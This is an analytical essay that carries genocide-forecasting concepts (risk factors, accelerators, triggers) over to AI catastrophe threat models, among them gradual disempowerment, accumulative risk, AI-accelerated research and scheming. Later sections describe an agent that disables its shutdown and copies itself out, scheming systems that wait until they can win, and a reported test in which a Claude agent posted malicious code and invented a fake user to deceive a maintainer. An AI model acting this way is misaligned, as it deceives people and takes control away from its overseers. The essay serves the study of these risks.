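# Structural conditions and proximate triggers in AI catastrophe scenarios

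## Risk factors, accelerators and triggers in atrocity forecasting

Researchers who forecast genocide and other mass killing sort its causes by how fast they change. Slow-changing causes, such as autocratic rule or a history of massacres, are usually called structural conditions or background risk factors. They can persist for decades, and they raise the chance of mass killing without determining when it happens. An accelerator is a development over weeks or months that raises the risk in a country already in danger. A trigger is an event, or a short chain of events, that starts a sharp escalation and without which the killing would not have happened when or how it did.

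The distinction between risk factors, accelerators and triggers also applies, though imperfectly, to the ways artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe. Some writers on AI risk worry most that people will gradually hand decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. Others fear a sudden event, such as an attack with an AI-designed weapon. Still others think a catastrophe requires both a weakened system and a trigger. Which view is right affects which signs are worth watching and how much time they would leave to act. Atrocity researchers have worked on the equivalent question since the 1990s and have been able to test their answers against real cases.

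### Which countries, and when

In *Systematic Early Warning of Humanitarian Emergencies*, the political scientists Harff and Gurr (1998) attributed genocide and politicide (the mass killing of people for their politics) to several layers of causes. Background conditions, such as political upheaval, are the most fundamental. Intervening conditions, such as splits within the ruling elite, affect whether upheaval turns into killing. The final layer is a short-term rise in accelerators, events that increase the danger. Researchers have to specify these beforehand on theoretical grounds, because once a genocide has happened almost any earlier event can look like a warning. Harff and Gurr also tracked de-accelerators, which lower the danger, and illustrated the method with the period before the 1994 genocide in Rwanda.

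In a 1996 paper on forecasting refugee flows, *Issues in Quantitative Modelling in the Early Warning of Refugee Migration*, Schmeidl and Jenkins observed that triggering events occur only days before people flee, or at almost the same moment. Most statistical methods in the social sciences could not separate events so close in time, so modellers had kept to slower causes. Schmeidl and Jenkins also suspected that the layers of causes overlap. Mass protest, for instance, can bring on the repression that drives people out, or it can give them an alternative to leaving.

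These layers gave rise to two separate tasks. Risk assessment identifies countries in danger from their slow-changing attributes. Early warning, in the narrower sense, identifies when killing is about to begin in one of those countries. Woocher (2007), in *Early Warning for the Prevention of Genocide and Mass Atrocities*, treats them as successive stages, in which analysts draw up a watch list from a periodic global assessment, then follow the listed countries close to real time. The list was practical because the UN office with the mandate to warn of genocide had two full-time professional staff when Woocher wrote.

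Monitoring has always been the weaker of the two stages. In *Conflict Prognosis*, a survey of early-warning models written for the Dutch foreign ministry, Van de Goor and Verstegen (1999) noted that researchers had tested the accelerator model of genocide only in retrospect. Harff (2004), in *Presentation Option Paper*, told an intergovernmental forum in Stockholm that risk assessment could not show more precisely when killing would begin. She had designed a pilot study to close this gap by monitoring high-risk countries daily through roughly 70 indicators, which are signs that analysts choose in advance to watch for. First results suggested that warning signs appear a few months before the killing starts, but the data were not public.

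A few months' warning would be barely enough to be useful. Schrodt and Gerner (1998), in *The Impact of Early Warning on Institutional Responses to Complex Humanitarian Crises*, say forecasts are useful between three months and a year ahead. With less than three months' notice, most non-military organisations cannot react in time. Beyond a year, forecasters can generally only name trends and hot spots.

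### Harff's structural model

Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, tested structural risk factors on their own. The CIA commissioned the study after President Clinton took up the cause of genocide early warning. Harff examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997 to find what distinguished the 35 that led to genocide or politicide from the 91 that did not. She defined genocide and politicide as sustained policies, by a government or a rival authority in a civil war, of destroying a group in whole or in part.

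The design comes from epidemiology. In a case-control study, researchers take people who have a disease (the cases) and comparable people who do not (the controls), and look for past differences between them. Harff's cases and controls were all countries already in crisis, so she compared Rwanda with Liberia, not with France. She entered each country's characteristics from one year before the killing began into a logistic regression, which uses them to estimate a probability. The final model included six risk factors.

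| Risk factor | Countries at greater risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Political upheaval in the previous 15 years | More upheaval | 1.70 |
| Earlier genocide or politicide | At least one since 1955 | 3.39 |
| Ideology of the ruling elite | Exclusionary: it justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain people | 2.55 |
| Type of regime | Autocracy | 3.50 |
| Ethnic character of the ruling elite | Elite represents an ethnic minority | 2.56 |
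| Openness to trade | Low | 2.58 |

An odds ratio of 3.50 means that, other factors being equal, the odds of genocide were three and a half times as high in autocracies as in full or partial democracies. Upheaval and trade vary by degree, so their odds ratios compare a country at the 75th percentile with one at the 25th.

No single risk factor raises the probability of genocide much, but several together do. A country in crisis with none of the six factors had a probability of about 3%, and autocracy alone raised it to about 9%. Harff estimates 52% for a country with high upheaval, a minority elite, low trade and autocracy, and 90% for one with all six factors. The uncertainty is large, with a confidence interval of 27% to 77% for the four-factor country.

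A condition can matter at one step towards a catastrophe but not at the next. Poor countries have more civil wars and regime collapses, and discrimination against ethnic minorities helps to cause ethnic war. Once a crisis had begun, however, neither poverty nor discrimination helped much to predict whether genocide would follow.

Harff gives the model's accuracy as 74%, which is the share of the 35 genocides that scored above her threshold (26 of them). Over all 126 crises, the model classified 92 correctly, or 73%. Woocher rearranged the same numbers into a form more useful to forecasters. The base rate, which a forecaster knows before looking at any risk factor, is the 28% of these crises that led to genocide. Genocide followed in 51% of the 51 crises above the threshold and 12% of the 75 below it. High scores were 2.7 times as common before genocides as in the other crises, so they are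 informative, but about half of them were false alarms, and nine genocides followed crises that scored below the threshold.

Harff fitted the model to these same crises. Woocher pointed out that Harff had not reported a test on other cases in any of her major publications, so the model could well perform worse on new crises.

Two of the nine misses are relevant to the distinction between slow and fast causes, because in each a single political event changed a structural condition faster than yearly data could register. Chile in 1973 and the Philippines in 1972 counted as democracies because the data came from the year before. Then General Pinochet overthrew the elected government in Chile, Ferdinand Marcos imposed martial law in the Philippines, and politicide followed in both countries. Harff traces three more misses to dating problems and argues that correcting all five raises the share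 of genocides correctly classified to 89%. This explanation is plausible for those cases, but it came after the fact and does not address the 25 false alarms.

Rapid escalation also made the watch lists less reliable. Woocher cites a count in which 18 of 39 genocides and politicides between 1955 and 2002 began less than a year after the surrounding crisis did. An annual list of countries already in conflict would miss many such cases. In Burundi in 1988, civil violence and genocide began in the same month. The list Harff presented in January 2004 included Sudan, with southerners and the Nuba as possible victims, but it didn't mention Darfur, where violent clashes had begun in early 2003.

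### What makes an event a trigger

A risk assessment can correctly identify a country at risk of mass killing without establishing when the killing will happen. *'The Symptoms of an Explosive Situation'*, the introduction to a study of how genocide develops over time, reports that the UN commissioner Majid Rahnema returned from Rwanda in 1962 and warned of a possible "gradual extermination of the majority of the Tutsi population". Harff's case list has a first round of mass killing there from December 1963 to June 1964, with 12,000 to 20,000 victims, but the 1994 genocide came 32 years after the warning.

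Policy documents commonly give very long lists of triggers. Straus (2015), in *Triggers of Mass Atrocities*, found that these included elections, droughts, assassinations, the discovery of natural resources and the commemoration of past crimes, a range so wide that it hardly narrows anything down. His working definition of a trigger was "an event or chain of events that initiate a sharp escalation in atrocity violence". He also drew out a counterfactual condition, that without the event the atrocity would not have happened, or not at that time, or not in that way. An event that fails this condition only marks the beginning of the violence.

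His clearest example is Burundi and Rwanda. In October 1993 Tutsi soldiers killed Burundi's first democratically elected president, a Hutu. Violence against Tutsis broke out in the countryside, the Tutsi-led army took reprisals, and a long civil war followed. In April 1994 attackers shot down a plane carrying the presidents of both countries over Kigali, Rwanda's capital. This set off the genocide in Rwanda, which killed between 500,000 and a million people in about 100 days. Little changed in Burundi, even though it had now lost two presidents in six months.

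Straus considers two explanations. The first is the state of each country. In Rwanda, three and a half years of civil war had already wrecked relations between the government and the Tutsi-led rebels. The second is what the event meant to people. Many Hutus in Burundi saw the murder of 1993 as proof that the Tutsi elite would never let them govern. In 1994, the main target was the Rwandan president, Juvénal Habyarimana, and the death of his Burundian counterpart did not fit into the political struggle in Burundi.

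Harff dates a genocide in Burundi from October 1993 to May 1994, with about 50,000 victims, so it was already under way when the plane came down. A new onset cannot be observed in a country where mass killing is already happening, so Burundi's lack of a visible reaction in April 1994 is weaker evidence than it would be for a country at peace. One pair of cases also cannot separate Straus's two explanations, because both the state of the country and the meaning of the event differed. The pair does support the narrower claim that the death of a president does not always have the same effect.

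Scholars and prosecutors still disagree about whether Hutu extremists had planned the Rwandan genocide well beforehand and used the 1994 plane crash that killed the president as an excuse to begin it, or whether the crash provoked the killing by itself. The perpetrators prefer the second account because it means that nobody planned the genocide. Straus leans towards the view that the assassination did change the situation, and that hardliners around the dead president then took control of the state and organised the killing. On this reading the trigger helped cause the genocide, but it did so through the decisions of a small number of people.

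Some atrocities have no trigger. Straus found an identifiable turning point in nearly all of the 16 cases he studied, but he gives North Korea as an example of a "slow burn", where deprivation, repression and persecution have continued at a fairly constant level without a clear starting event.

### Carrying the layers over to AI

In writing on AI risk, a threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could lead to a catastrophe, including the source of the harm and the safeguards that would have to fail. In a simple invented example, companies and governments spend several years giving AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) increasing access to their computers, while the staff who could check the agents' work lose the time or skill to do it. A rival's product launch then pushes one company to drop a review step and double its number of agents within a few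 weeks. Finally, one agent pursuing a badly specified goal disables its shutdown mechanism and copies itself to outside machines. The result is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer constrain, correct or stop an AI system.

In this story, the growing dependence and weakening oversight are the structural conditions, the hurried expansion is an accelerator, and the disabling of the shutdown mechanism is the trigger. An intervening condition would be anything that determines whether a failure spreads, such as who in the company has the authority to halt all the agents and whether that person would dare to use it. Without the trigger, people would lose control gradually, with no specific date when it happened.

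Applying this scheme to AI is an analogy, and the statistical part does not transfer. Harff had data on 35 genocides and 91 crises without one. No comparable list of AI catastrophes exists, so nobody can calculate a base rate or an odds ratio, or test how many cases a risk threshold would miss. Researchers could study smaller AI failures, but it is unclear whether these have the same causes as a catastrophe would. Researchers can also compare countries, because there are many of them and they are separate enough, whereas a worldwide loss of control would be a single case with nothing to compare it to.

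Intent also complicates the comparison with AI catastrophe. Harff's definition of genocide requires authorities who intend to destroy a group, and Straus's account of triggers depends on leaders who exploit them. Some AI threat models include comparable actors, such as a faction that uses AI to seize power. In others, nobody intends the harm, and there may be no human decision that a diplomat or regulator could influence between the trigger and the catastrophe.

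Structural conditions and triggers also differ less in how fast they change for AI than for atrocities. Most of Harff's factors change over years, so annual figures are usually good enough. AI systems and their uses can change within months, so structural assessments could routinely be out of date when they matter, as the one for Chile was in 1973.

Two practices from atrocity forecasting transfer to AI catastrophe scenarios better than its numbers do. The first is writing down the indicators before the event. The second is recording dangerous situations that did not end in catastrophe. Woocher could count the false alarms only because Harff had collected 91 crises in which no genocide took place.

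## The view that slow erosion is the main danger

Some researchers think AI is most likely to cause a catastrophe by gradually weakening the institutions that people depend on. In their view, structural conditions are the main cause, and a trigger at most determines when the collapse comes. Some of them expect many separate harms to wear society down until a shock breaks it. Others expect people to lose their influence because economies and governments no longer need them, which could happen without any shock.

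### Structural risk

In the late 2010s, most analysts sorted the risks of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories tend to cover only the last step in a causal chain. They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives so that even competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices.

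One historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one much-debated reading, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start the war and widen it, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI could put similar pressure on nuclear deterrence. If better data analysis let one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the other state might escalate first in a crisis for fear of losing them, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

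Competition can also contribute to what looks like a plain accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

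Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many such situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. This nearly reverses Straus's test for a trigger, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the event. If the structural view is right, many AI disasters would still have happened without their triggers, only a little later. The Uber case only partly supports this. One engineer who insisted on keeping the brake enabled might have saved that pedestrian, though the pressure to cut corners would have remained.

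### The accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies this kind of reasoning to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. She contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which very advanced AI causes one abrupt disaster, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, smaller disruptions caused by AI build up and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. No single AI system has to be superintelligent or hostile. The disruptions include disinformation, surveillance and job losses, which researchers usually treat as ethical or social problems. Kasirzadeh compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which individually do little damage.

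She describes the process in four steps, taken from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect each other.

1. **Perturbation.** Something goes wrong locally, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. **Propagation.** The effects spread through connections, as when a small trading error sets off a chain of automated responses in financial markets.
3. **Amplification.** The effects grow, either because other systems build on the faulty output or because the effects feed back to where they began. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
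4. **Transition.** Once the system has passed a critical threshold, a small further disturbance changes the whole of it abruptly.

In the accumulative hypothesis, many different AI systems cause disturbances that each affect only some parts of society. As these disturbances overlap, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new one is harder to contain than the last.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

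| Part of the scenario | What happens | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Structural condition |
| Insecurity | Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids; private labs with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens | Structural condition |
| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies adopt mass surveillance much as autocracies do | Structural condition |
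| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs; the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth | Structural condition |
| Rights infringement | People censor themselves, and AI systems enable discriminatory profiling | Structural condition |
| Cyberattack on power grids across three continents | Billions of people lose electricity | Trigger |
| Aftermath | Markets crash, riots spread, AI failures disrupt healthcare and communications, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars | Collapse |

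The scenario has no clear accelerator, although the increasingly sophisticated attacks by hijacked devices come close to being one. The structural conditions still matter after the trigger. Markets collapse because AI-driven manipulation had already destabilised them, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.

However, the trigger does not fit the hypothesis well. Kasirzadeh argues that a "modest perturbation" could be enough once society has become fragile, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The scenario therefore shows how erosion could make a large shock worse, but gives less support to the idea that erosion could make a small shock fatal.

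### Why separate harms might combine

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives a fuller account of how the harms would interact. Bales claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will interact to do much more damage than the sum of what each would have done alone, and that the combined damage will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Bales starts from a fairly ordinary future in which no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. Under these assumptions, harms interact mainly by weakening society's capacity to deal with other harms. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. A series of cyberattacks can exhaust the officials who respond to them, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.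 Rich people have the most power to act but may have less reason to than anyone else, because they can pay for private hospitals and gated communities. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

From there Bales sees three routes to catastrophe. A few people, companies or states might gain extreme and lasting power. Or competing groups might hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable targets, such as economic output, at the expense of human wellbeing. Neither outcome needs an identifiable starting event. The third route is a takeover by AI systems, which is usually imagined as sudden. Bales argues that erosion would make a takeover easier, because AI systems that already held much of society's power would need less capability to seize the rest, and a divided society would be less likely to stop them. So people who mainly fear a takeover also have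 reason to worry about erosion.

Bales deliberately leaves out most of the ways things could go well. He acknowledges that AI might help cyber defence more than attack, and that a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that also reduces other harms. The omission is reasonable for a threat model, since engineers planning a space mission also concentrate on what could fail. But it means his paper cannot show whether the interactions would make things worse on balance, and he claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve further study.

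Others have applied the same reasoning to a single area. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that falling shared prosperity, impaired learning and unequal access to AI could polarise societies. The paper treats these problems, which may look short-term, as possible first stages of a catastrophic transition.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems' dependence on people may matter more. They need human work and thought to function, so they cannot neglect people for long. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it. If AI can replace people in most roles, these systems will need people less,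 and people will have less influence over them.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and around 60% of output has gone to workers for more than a century. People spend their wages on what they want, which gives companies a reason to produce it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move into others, but AI might compete with people at nearly all cognitive work. Companies that insist on close human oversight could then lose out to those that do not. Workers who expect a skill to be automated also have less reason to learn it, which makes automating it more attractive.

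As income shifts away from workers, the economy responds less to what they want. People might still be rich in absolute terms, through investments or state payments. In a harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable.

Wages may not give much warning that workers are about to lose their economic power. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. The model only illustrates a possible path, but on that path workers would be doing well shortly before the loss.

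Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. Harmful ideologies can flourish, but those that ruin the communities that adopt them tend to disappear with those communities. If AI systems come to create, select and pass on much of culture, a harmful ideology could persist despite the damage it does to people.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. This did little harm, but a cultural pattern had spread partly because machines reproduced it easily.

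*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that disempowerment begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they later use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted election results. Bales thinks disinformation campaigns, a related issue, have plausibly had little effect on election outcomes so far, so it is far from settled that disempowerment begins in culture.

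Governments have had a reason to provide education and political rights because they needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. States that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. AI could put many more governments in that position if AI profits replaced wages as the main source of tax. Automated surveillance and weapons could also replace police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted and carried out the laws.

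Using one of these systems to correct another could create a new problem in the second. If the state taxed AI companies and distributed the money to replace lost wages, citizens would depend on the state for their income when it no longer depended on them for its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, since the economic problem becomes a political one. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

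*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) offers a mathematical version of part of this argument. It proves that what an AI gains from trading with people falls to zero as its dependence on them ends. Institutions can protect people only while

*D* + *C* > *s*,

where *D* is the AI's dependence on people, *C* is what a conflict would cost the AI, and *s* is the share of resources that people need. A growing economy does not help by itself, because it gives an AI that does not care about people no reason to provide for them. Laws could keep *C* high, but only if someone enforced them, and people would then have to rely on the enforcer's values. The proof assumes an AI that wants the resources people have and does not care about them. Kulveit and colleagues do not need such an AI, because in their account companies, governments and individuals produce the same result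 by following their own incentives.

### Catastrophe without a trigger

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis includes a trigger by definition, but gradual disempowerment may not have one. For example, a company might automate a department, a ministry might let an AI system draft a regulation, and a lonely person might come to prefer an AI companion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such decisions could add up to a permanent loss of human influence without a sudden advance in AI or any plan by AI systems to take power. Undoing any one of these decisions would hardly change the outcome, so none would count as a trigger in Straus's sense.

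Without a triggering event, the difference between a catastrophe and a long decline is less obvious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes that people are permanently disempowered once they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. It represents human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but a low score describes only one point in time, and people might still recover. Under this definition, people could pass a point of no return without any noticeable event.

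The closest parallel in atrocity research is North Korea, Straus's example of a "slow burn". The case shows that a catastrophe can be grave and lasting without a trigger. But the harm there has stayed fairly constant and outsiders can recognise it, whereas gradual disempowerment would get worse over time and might look like prosperity for much of the way. Even a totalitarian government also needs people to staff its security forces, and AI could remove that last dependence. Slow burns were rare among the atrocities Straus studied, although he did not choose his cases at random.

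A gradual process could still be quick by historical standards, taking perhaps a decade or two. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, though these figures are one person's judgement.

People may be slow to react to erosion because it has no obvious moment to react to. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that harm can build up through repeated everyday use without any single event that clearly breaks a rule. Such harm is hard to assess and attracts less attention than a disaster that people can easily picture. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, describes governments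 that rush to help whenever part of the economy visibly collapses, while people's slower loss of economic influence continues unchecked. In that case, dramatic incidents would make erosion worse by distracting governments from it. Bales, by contrast, suggests that an accident could lead to better regulation. Neither idea has much evidence behind it yet.

### Recovery, tracking and resistance

One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local failure can quickly become global, as happened with Covid. Her reply explains how a collapse could spread everywhere but not why it would be permanent, and the economies that Covid disrupted around the world did recover.

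In "Gradual Disempowerment", Kulveit and colleagues note that even the most abusive past regimes relied on people and eventually fell if they failed to meet basic human needs. A society that ran on AI labour would not have this limit. The argument depends on AI replacing people almost completely, including in physical work and in maintaining the machines, because people keep some leverage as long as important work still needs them.

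Another objection is that nobody could track so many small, interacting harms, which would make the accumulative model useless for prediction. Kasirzadeh considers the model's complexity an advantage because it directs attention to interactions that simpler models leave out. She proposes a network of bodies that would monitor different sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. But she leaves open how to set the critical thresholds and how to tell when society is approaching one. Until someone answers those questions, almost any bad news about AI could count as evidence of accumulation, and the absence of a collapse would never count against the model. Harff, by contrast, could check her model of genocide against crises that had passed without one.

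Researchers have begun to measure narrower forms of disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's real use of large language models and distinguishes it from simply deferring to the AI. It would affect society as a whole if teams of people and AI produced work that departs from human values and still outcompeted people working alone, because more and more important work would then depart from those values. Conversations can provide evidence about whether the work departs from human values, but testing whether such teams outcompete people working alone would require data on markets and institutions.

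Jedlička (2026) makes the most detailed critique in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe societies that slide towards catastrophe with little resistance. In his view, their feedback loops only reinforce the danger, whereas people in real societies notice what is happening and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. People displaced by AI may be better able to organise, because many will be highly skilled professionals. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, since the United States, China and the European Union regulate AI and protect workers in very different ways.

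This criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh. She allows for temporary recoveries, and her surveillance example includes resistance, although it only provokes more surveillance. Jedlička's historical cases also support a weaker claim than he needs. They show that people resist disruptive technology, but he concedes that the revolts' direct effects were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to predict and suppress unrest. That would work only after governments had automated much of their security, so much depends on whether serious opposition forms before then.

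Opposition could also come through ordinary politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but doubt that governments will respond to voters whose taxes and labour they no longer need. The experience of oil states lends this doubt some support. But an established democracy might not change in the same way if its income came from AI, particularly if voters saw the danger early.

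Jedlička predicts that the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity". People who believed they were about to lose their livelihoods or their say in government might revolt well before AI could replace them. Slow erosion would then produce its own triggers, and the first might be a human reaction to AI rather than a failure or attack by an AI system.

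## The view that a sudden event is the main danger

Other researchers expect an AI catastrophe to be abrupt. They think a single event, such as an AI system escaping human control or someone releasing an engineered virus, could overwhelm even a society whose institutions worked well. On this view the trigger is the main cause of the catastrophe, and it could come before anyone outside a few companies had noticed a problem.

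### One decisive moment

The decisive hypothesis is that existential risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events caused by superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything). Kasirzadeh contrasts it with her accumulative hypothesis and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in 2020 that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history", the point at which humanity failed.

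Ord's remark is partly a definition, so it cannot show what would cause a catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment could also have a point of no return. People who think the trigger matters most therefore have to explain why the break would happen suddenly.

The traditional argument rests on the ideas that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, and that most goals give a system reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that such arguments usually leave out the physical steps and present catastrophe as the default result of building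 a superintelligence.

These two ideas explain why a system might seek power, but not why people would have no time to stop it. People would have no time only if the system's abilities grew very quickly or it hid its intentions. In a third kind of scenario, the AI needs no goals of its own because a person uses it to do something irreversible.

### AI research that speeds itself up

AI companies improve their models by writing code, running experiments and inventing better training methods. If AI does more of this work, the models improve faster and can then do even more of it. At some point this loop might take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months.

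The best evidence on how far this has gone comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

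Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on the amount of computing power its developers train it with and on how efficient their methods are. The growth rates of the two add up:

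*g*(capability) = *g*(computing power) + *g*(methods)

If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast as before to double the combined rate of progress. If the two had contributed equally to past progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies labour about tenfold, though the figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiplier of about twelve.

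A calculation by Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) starts from different data. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, the overall gain in a researcher's productivity is

*U* = 8^*β*,

where *β* is the share of working time that the researcher used to spend on code. Someone who spent a third of the time coding becomes twice as productive, and someone who spent half becomes 2.8 times as productive. Because 8 happens to be close to *e*², the answer barely changes if coding can replace other research work a little more or less easily than the simple version assumes. The weak point is the measure itself, since eight times as much code need not be eight times as useful.

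*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Some informed observers had expected a much smaller speed-up. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, cited in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

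In atrocity forecasting terms, a doubling of research speed is an accelerator. The trigger would come later, when the loop could sustain itself or when it produced a system that nobody could control. METR (2026) argued in a May review that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, so there may be no clear starting point.

This mechanism does require research to get faster first, which the companies can measure. But even people with good information disagree about what the measurements show. Anthropic's written threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic stated in its stock-market flotation documents that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*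 (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

### A system that waits until it can win

An AI system whose goals differ from its developers' has a reason to behave well while they can still retrain it or shut it down. It might cooperate for years and then act against them once it was likely to succeed. The trigger would be the system's own decision about when to act, so the danger would be spread unevenly over time.

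The safety organisation Apollo Research calls this kind of covert pursuit of misaligned goals scheming. Its 2026 paper *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* describes how scheming could combine with automated research. In this scenario, a company uses a highly capable system to develop its next models without realising that the system is scheming, and the system passes its goals on to those models. Each generation could then be more capable than the last and no easier to correct.

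In this case, the event could happen without any visible warning. A safe system and a scheming system that is waiting for its chance would both behave well, so good behaviour does little to tell them apart. Chin compares the situation to Chile in 1973, where President Allende's coalition increased its share of the vote to 44% in March and the army overthrew him in September. Chile was also among the cases that Harff's model missed.

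The comparison is less discouraging than it looks, because Chile did have a warning in June of that year, when a rebel tank regiment attacked the presidential palace. Observers could detect a plot in the army from the army's behaviour, though not from election results or yearly data on the type of regime.

AI systems might also give themselves away through clumsy early attempts. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code and then invented a second user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. The agent in the UK test was willing to deceive people but showed no patience, since a system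 waiting for a better opportunity would be unlikely to expose itself in a test. Developers can train such behaviour away, but they cannot easily tell whether they have removed the motive or taught the system to hide it.

### A single act of misuse

AI could also help someone make a biological weapon. In Chin's version, a company releases an AI tool for designing biological molecules, and a malicious person uses it to design, produce and release a pathogen. The trigger is the release of the pathogen. This scenario only requires AI to make some of the steps easier, and it doesn't require the AI to have hidden goals.

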